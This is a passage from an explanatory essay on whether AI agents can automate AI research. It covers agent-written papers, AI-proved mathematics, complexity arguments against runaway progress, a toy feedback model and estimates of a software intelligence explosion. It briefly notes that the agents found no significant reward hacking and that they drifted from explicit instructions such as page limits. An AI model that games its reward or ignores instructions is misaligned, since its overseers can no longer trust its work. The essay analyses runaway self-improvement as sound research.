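### Choosing the evidence

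Epoch AI's agents at least had a number to raise and a fixed way of measuring it. Lyu and colleagues gave agents more freedom in how they measured progress on five tasks about pretraining language models. An agent could normally test its ideas in three full-sized training runs. In the looser version, it could divide the computing power of two of those runs among up to 20 tests, using smaller models or less data. Researchers usually save money this way, but only GPT-5.4 got better results, and it used little of that computing power. Claude Opus 4.6 used much of it and did worse than in the normal version.

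In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data differs too much from a model's training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and processors for its experiments. It had to write a conference paper, which one of the original paper's authors then reviewed.

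The agents did the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and both reviewers noticed that these ideas resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. The problems began when small experiments, mostly on artificial or hand-picked data, seemed to rule those ideas out. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction in the remaining 110. It wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had sought could work, a conclusion its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

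Kirgis and colleagues found five kinds of failure in the logs. The agents misjudged what would count as publishable research, responded unimaginatively when an experiment was inadequate, and did not backtrack from dead ends. They also managed their resources badly, leaving more than half of the model budget unspent, and gradually lost track of explicit instructions such as the page limit.

A model reviewed the agents' drafts over about 15 rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. In earlier experiments, the written feedback that improved prompts had contained the missing facts. These reviews identified problems but did not supply a better experiment, and because no draft passed, the verdicts gave the agents little basis for choosing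 between directions.

GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems on the second question, though it mismanaged its budget differently, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the main runs. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, perhaps because they had no score to inflate.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to produce a paper whatever the outcome, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team also disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or stuck to their early conclusions.

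Even in this test, people chose the questions. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety body, says in its *Technical primer* that AI systems at AI companies propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, people make less than 10 per cent of the decisions about direction. Both accounts could be right if people keep the few decisions that matter most.

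### Proofs that a checker can only accept or reject

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI systems can find something new with very little feedback. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, more than were solved between 1992 and 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

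A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a formal proof and either accepts or rejects the proof. It can locate a faulty step, but it doesn't measure how close a failed approach came to working or indicate what to try next.

In October, OpenAI published the largest batch of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and got 372 results, of which 63 per cent were full solutions and 27 per cent were solutions of special cases. That is about one result for every 11 problems, and one full solution for every 17. Each result took about three hours of computing on average. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt.

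An earlier set of solutions to ten long-open problems cost only about $2,000 in model use. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, adds that the model found the arguments before it wrote the formal versions. A formal checker therefore can't have guided the search for the arguments.

Blind trial and error could not have worked on this scale. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and only two options look reasonable at each step. There are 2^1000 possible proofs, or about 10^301, so a blind search that can check only complete proofs would almost never find a correct one. But if the model can tell right after each step whether it chose wrongly, it needs only about 1,500 tries, because about half of its first choices are right and the rest take a second try.

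Real proofs fall between these extremes. A model can test a claim on small cases, or check whether a lemma (an intermediate result) would be enough to finish the proof. It learns little from the final verdict but a lot from reasoning during the attempt, and knowledge of past proofs narrows the options worth considering. Informed search can therefore succeed with very sparse outside feedback when the proposer can judge its own intermediate steps.

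Testing many candidates can turn up a counterexample, but only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, so most were not of a kind that this method would find. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. It is harder to tell how many approaches the model tried for each problem, because OpenAI published summaries of its attempts for only ten of the 372.

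The proofs are also a reason not to dismiss research that recombines known techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer repeats the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse. In OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, he recognised one of his own tricks, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He called the solutions "deeply creative", though a judge looking for new techniques might have classed them as combinations of known ones.

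AI research gives a proposer fewer ways to judge intermediate steps than mathematics does. Models can predict the results of some experiments, but whether a training method works depends on how real networks behave, and finding out usually takes a noisy training run. Kimi K3's new coefficients for Muon were nearly perfect in theory but slightly worse in practice. The mathematicians who posed the open problems had also decided what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what evidence would be convincing, and reviewers objected mainly to those decisions.

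## What each answer implies for the speed of AI progress

Two easily confused arguments against runaway AI progress appeal to complexity. Allen and Greaves argued that minds get harder to understand the more closely people study them. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that better minds get harder to build, whether or not anyone understands them. Which argument applies to automated research depends on how it finds improvements.

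Allen and Greaves's argument does not apply to blind search, which needs a score but not a theory. Naam's argument applies fully, because if good changes become ten times rarer, a blind search needs ten times as many trials to find one. Neither argument applies much to gradient descent, but most of a training recipe has no gradient.

Informed search is a harder case because the knowledge that lets a proposer beat chance is a kind of understanding, even if it is spread across a language model's weights and no person shares it. If AI systems become harder to understand, the proposer's success rate falls towards that of blind search. The complexity brake then applies again, as a limit on the proposer. Unlike in 2011, however, the proposer can now improve too.

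### When better minds get harder to build

Naam starts from computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard, because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to N², where N is the size of the problem.

Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind also grows with the square of its intelligence, and a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The AI can handle a design problem twice as hard as the team could, but this makes its successor only √2 times as intelligent as the AI, a gain of about 40 per cent. That successor has a smaller advantage over its maker, so it can improve on itself by only 19 per cent. The next gain is 9 per cent, and all the gains after the first AI never amount to more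 than one doubling.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that this calculation gives every generation the same resources. The same curve could mean that each doubling of intelligence takes more resources than the last, which would stop progress only when no more could be found. An AI can buy or earn more computing power, and it can copy itself, so a million copies could design the next generation instead of one. In the version of Naam's post that Gwern quotes, the AI's successor was only 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI. Gwern objects that an AI could do better than that by copying itself. Naam has since corrected the figure.

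Gwern also objects that the discouraging results in complexity theory mostly concern perfect answers to the worst cases. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a problem that becomes intractable as it grows. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible route. AI research does not need the best possible recipe either. Random search did well in the old architecture spaces because a network from the best 1 per cent was good enough.

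Gwern also argues that small advantages compound. A chess program that wins 94 per cent of its games against the world champion wins about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This is a good reason to take slightly superhuman systems seriously, but it doesn't show how quickly they can be built. The relevant argument for speed is the one about resources. It starts from Naam's premise that each doubling takes more resources than the last, and concludes that progress accelerates if the available resources grow faster than the amount required.

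Naam's best evidence is the feedback loop in chip design. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and a great many processors to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. Yet the time the industry took to double its chips' performance stayed roughly constant, which shows that feedback alone isn't enough to shorten it. However, Intel's chips did not replace its engineers, so a chip twice as fast did not give the company twice as many people to think of the next design. An AI system that does the research itself would remove that limit.

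### Whether only the recipe has to be searched

One could reply that gradient descent finds a model's billions of weights, so blind search is needed only for the training recipe, which is short. For example, the file that Karpathy's agent edits has about 630 lines.

Steven Byrnes makes the best case for separating the two in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks.) He compares the human genome to the code for training a model, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. Evolution's only counterpart is then the engineers who write the code, whose work Byrnes calls intelligent design. He notes that people had invented and understood all the well-known learning algorithms, and that automated searches had at most adjusted their settings.

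Byrnes explains that automated search suits programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. Image classifiers fit this description because they can label thousands of pictures a second and must recognize objects such as trucks from every angle. Learning algorithms don't fit it, because people can write them using a few general principles, such as that things tend to be made of other things. A learning algorithm may also need weeks on a large computer cluster to show what it can do.

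Having fewer things to adjust helps only if researchers can learn enough from small, quick runs. A recipe with 50 equally important settings on a round bowl takes about 170 blind trials to get halfway to the optimum. If each trial were a two-month training run and the trials had to run one after another, they would take about 28 years.

A short recipe can still be hard to find if many parts have to be right together. If a new method takes 20 lines of code and each line has 1,000 plausible versions, there are 10^60 candidates. The reply is therefore about half right. Leaving the weights out makes the search far smaller, but every trial in the remaining search takes a lot of compute.

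Byrnes contrasted human engineers with automated searches that nobody understands. Language-model agents fit neither description, because they automate the outer loop but work much as engineers do, with prior knowledge, hypotheses and tests. Kimi K3 wrote a tiny artificial problem to find the bug in its optimiser, which no evolutionary process would do. Byrnes's argument therefore counts against blind search but doesn't count against automation in general.

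### A small model of the feedback

A simple model makes it easier to see what would have to be true for progress to run away. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Let A be the quality of the best AI system, and suppose that this system does all the research on its successor, using a fixed set of computers. Each successful trial improves A by the same percentage. Three exponents describe what happens as A rises:

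- β is how fast the hit rate falls as systems improve and the easy gains run out.
- γ is how far better systems raise the hit rate by proposing better changes.
- δ is how far better systems multiply the number of trials, by working faster or making experiments cheaper.

The percentage growth of A per month is then proportional to

A^(γ + δ − β)

Suppose the system starts with 1,000 trials a month, of which 2 per cent succeed, and each success makes it 1 per cent better. It has 20 successes a month and grows by about 20 per cent. If A doubles, with β = 1 and δ = 0.6, the number of trials rises to 1,516. For a blind proposer, γ is 0, so the hit rate halves to 1 per cent and the system has about 15 successes, 0.76 times as many as before. If γ is 0.6, the hit rate falls only to about 1.5 per cent, and the system has about 23 successes, 1.15 times as many as before.

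| | Blind proposer (γ = 0) | Informed proposer (γ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | × 0.76 | × 1.15 |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.0 months | 3.2 months |
| Time for the fifth doubling | 12 months | 1.9 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 48 months | 0.9 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 15.6 years | 19 months |

The two proposers look almost the same at first. The informed proposer's hit rate also keeps falling, by about a quarter with every doubling, but its progress accelerates anyway because the number of trials rises faster than the hit rate falls. A falling hit rate therefore doesn't rule out runaway progress, which depends on whether γ + δ is larger than β.

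Two earlier results bear on these exponents, though neither gives a value for a whole laboratory. The gap between the best and worst models in Bansal and colleagues' tests suggests that better proposers can have much higher hit rates, at least on small tasks with room for improvement. Fable 5 slowed down after its first day on the speedrun, as we would expect if β is high and the proposer stays the same.

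Economists' models of AI research have a similar form. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out the usual one, in which A measures computational efficiency. A system that is twice as efficient can run as twice as many copies on the same computers. Twice as many copies do more research, but less than twice as much, because they duplicate some of each other's work. This corresponds to δ. The paper points out that such a model describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, since the copies never get cleverer. The exponent γ is a crude way to include improvements in the copies' intelligence.

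Taken literally, the informed case reaches infinite quality after 25 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a reason this can't happen, which applies well before any physical limit. Improvements feed back in steps, because someone has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can help with the next. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many steps fit into any period, and quality stays finite however large each gain is. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but a vertical asymptote would require the time per step to shrink towards zero.

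### Forethought's estimates

The best-known attempt to quantify this feedback is *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), from the research group Forethought. It examines what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the stock of computers stayed the same. It calls runaway progress under these conditions a software intelligence explosion.

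Their toy example has one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the AI's efficiency, so that the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. The tipping point is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

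Outside the toy example, Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the model above, r is (γ + δ) / β, which is 0.6 for the blind proposer and 1.2 for the informed one.

For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical constraints. Eth and Davidson raise these figures to between 1 and 4 because the estimates leave out some kinds of improvement. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computers for experiments, which automated researchers would not have. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at 30 to 60 per cent.

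Both illustrative proposers fall inside that final range, so the estimate doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. The historical data are also limited because Epoch AI measured research effort by counting researchers, and human researchers did not become several times more intelligent between 2012 and 2022. The data are therefore evidence of how fast gains became harder to find for proposers of roughly constant ability, but they provide very little evidence about γ, where informed search differs most from blind search.

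Software progress could be fast for a while even if it later fizzled out. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. A Forethought follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives a rough estimate of a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

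### What a trial costs

All of this depends on how many trials a fixed set of computers can run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists a shortage of computing power among the factors that could dampen the feedback. If a laboratory added a million automated researchers but no processors, most of them could be left waiting to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 using data from four AI companies, but two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the simpler version, research labour could substitute for computing power. In the other, which accounted for useful experiments getting bigger as the leading models do, more of either was of little use without more of the other.

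An informed proposer can substitute prediction for some experiments. The predictions that Bansal and colleagues tested replaced four or five experiments by picking out a promising candidate in advance. A blind proposer learns whether a change is good only by running it, so a shortage of computing power hurts blind search most.

The need for larger experiments could still prevent runaway growth in an informed search. Suppose experiments have to get larger as systems improve, so that doubling A yields only 20 per cent more trials instead of 52 per cent. That lowers δ from 0.6 to about 0.26. The informed proposer's growth rate then falls by 9 per cent with each doubling instead of rising by 15 per cent.

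Eth and Davidson give reasons to expect small experiments to remain useful. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Training time is a separate obstacle. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each later run takes 75 per cent as long, any number would fit into eight months.

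Small experiments help less if the most valuable changes look unimpressive at small sizes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes they tested helped about equally at every size. The large exception was the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grew with computing power, and the switch accounted for most of the gains they could explain.

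A hypothetical method might match its rival in the smallest training runs but gain a factor of 1.6 in computing efficiency over it with each tenfold increase in training size. After six such increases, it would be almost 17 times as efficient. A greedy search would discard it at the smallest size, where it looks no better. A blind search could find it only by running large trials of many candidates. An informed proposer might have a reason to expect the advantage to grow, and could test a few sizes to check.

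### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders their first detailed look at whether this feedback had begun. It draws on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

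According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

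Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. The measured speed of progress also depends on the choice of scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess computers, which have improved roughly linearly in rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Doubling the speed of progress on an index is therefore not the same as doubling the growth rate of A.

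### More trials or better ones

Outside observers can't tell from a faster pace of progress how the research finds its improvements. In the model's starting month, 1,000 trials with a 2 per cent hit rate gave 20 successes. A laboratory can double that by running 2,000 trials that are no better chosen, or by raising the hit rate to 4 per cent.

Coding agents could easily produce the first kind of speed-up. If code that used to take a researcher three days to write now takes an hour, she can test many more ideas, even if the ideas are no better. Other changes can also raise the pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration on three of its four measures, around the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer within the same few months, so the cause could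 not be determined from the timing.

A single measurement showing that growth is twice as fast is consistent with both the blind and the informed case, but the two imply different growth afterwards. Suppose a laboratory with a blind proposer doubles its number of trials once, by automating its coding. Its growth rate doubles, then falls by 24 per cent with every doubling of A, returning to its original level after two and a half doublings. In the informed case, the growth rate takes five doublings of A to double, and then keeps rising.

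Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how they divide their computing power and how their researchers spend their time, which would help show whether the number of trials had risen. To find out whether the trials had improved, a laboratory could measure γ by giving last year's model and this year's model the same program and the same number of experiments, then comparing their hit rates. It could measure β by giving one model last year's program and then this year's. Testing random changes to both programs would show how much of either hit rate was due to knowledge.
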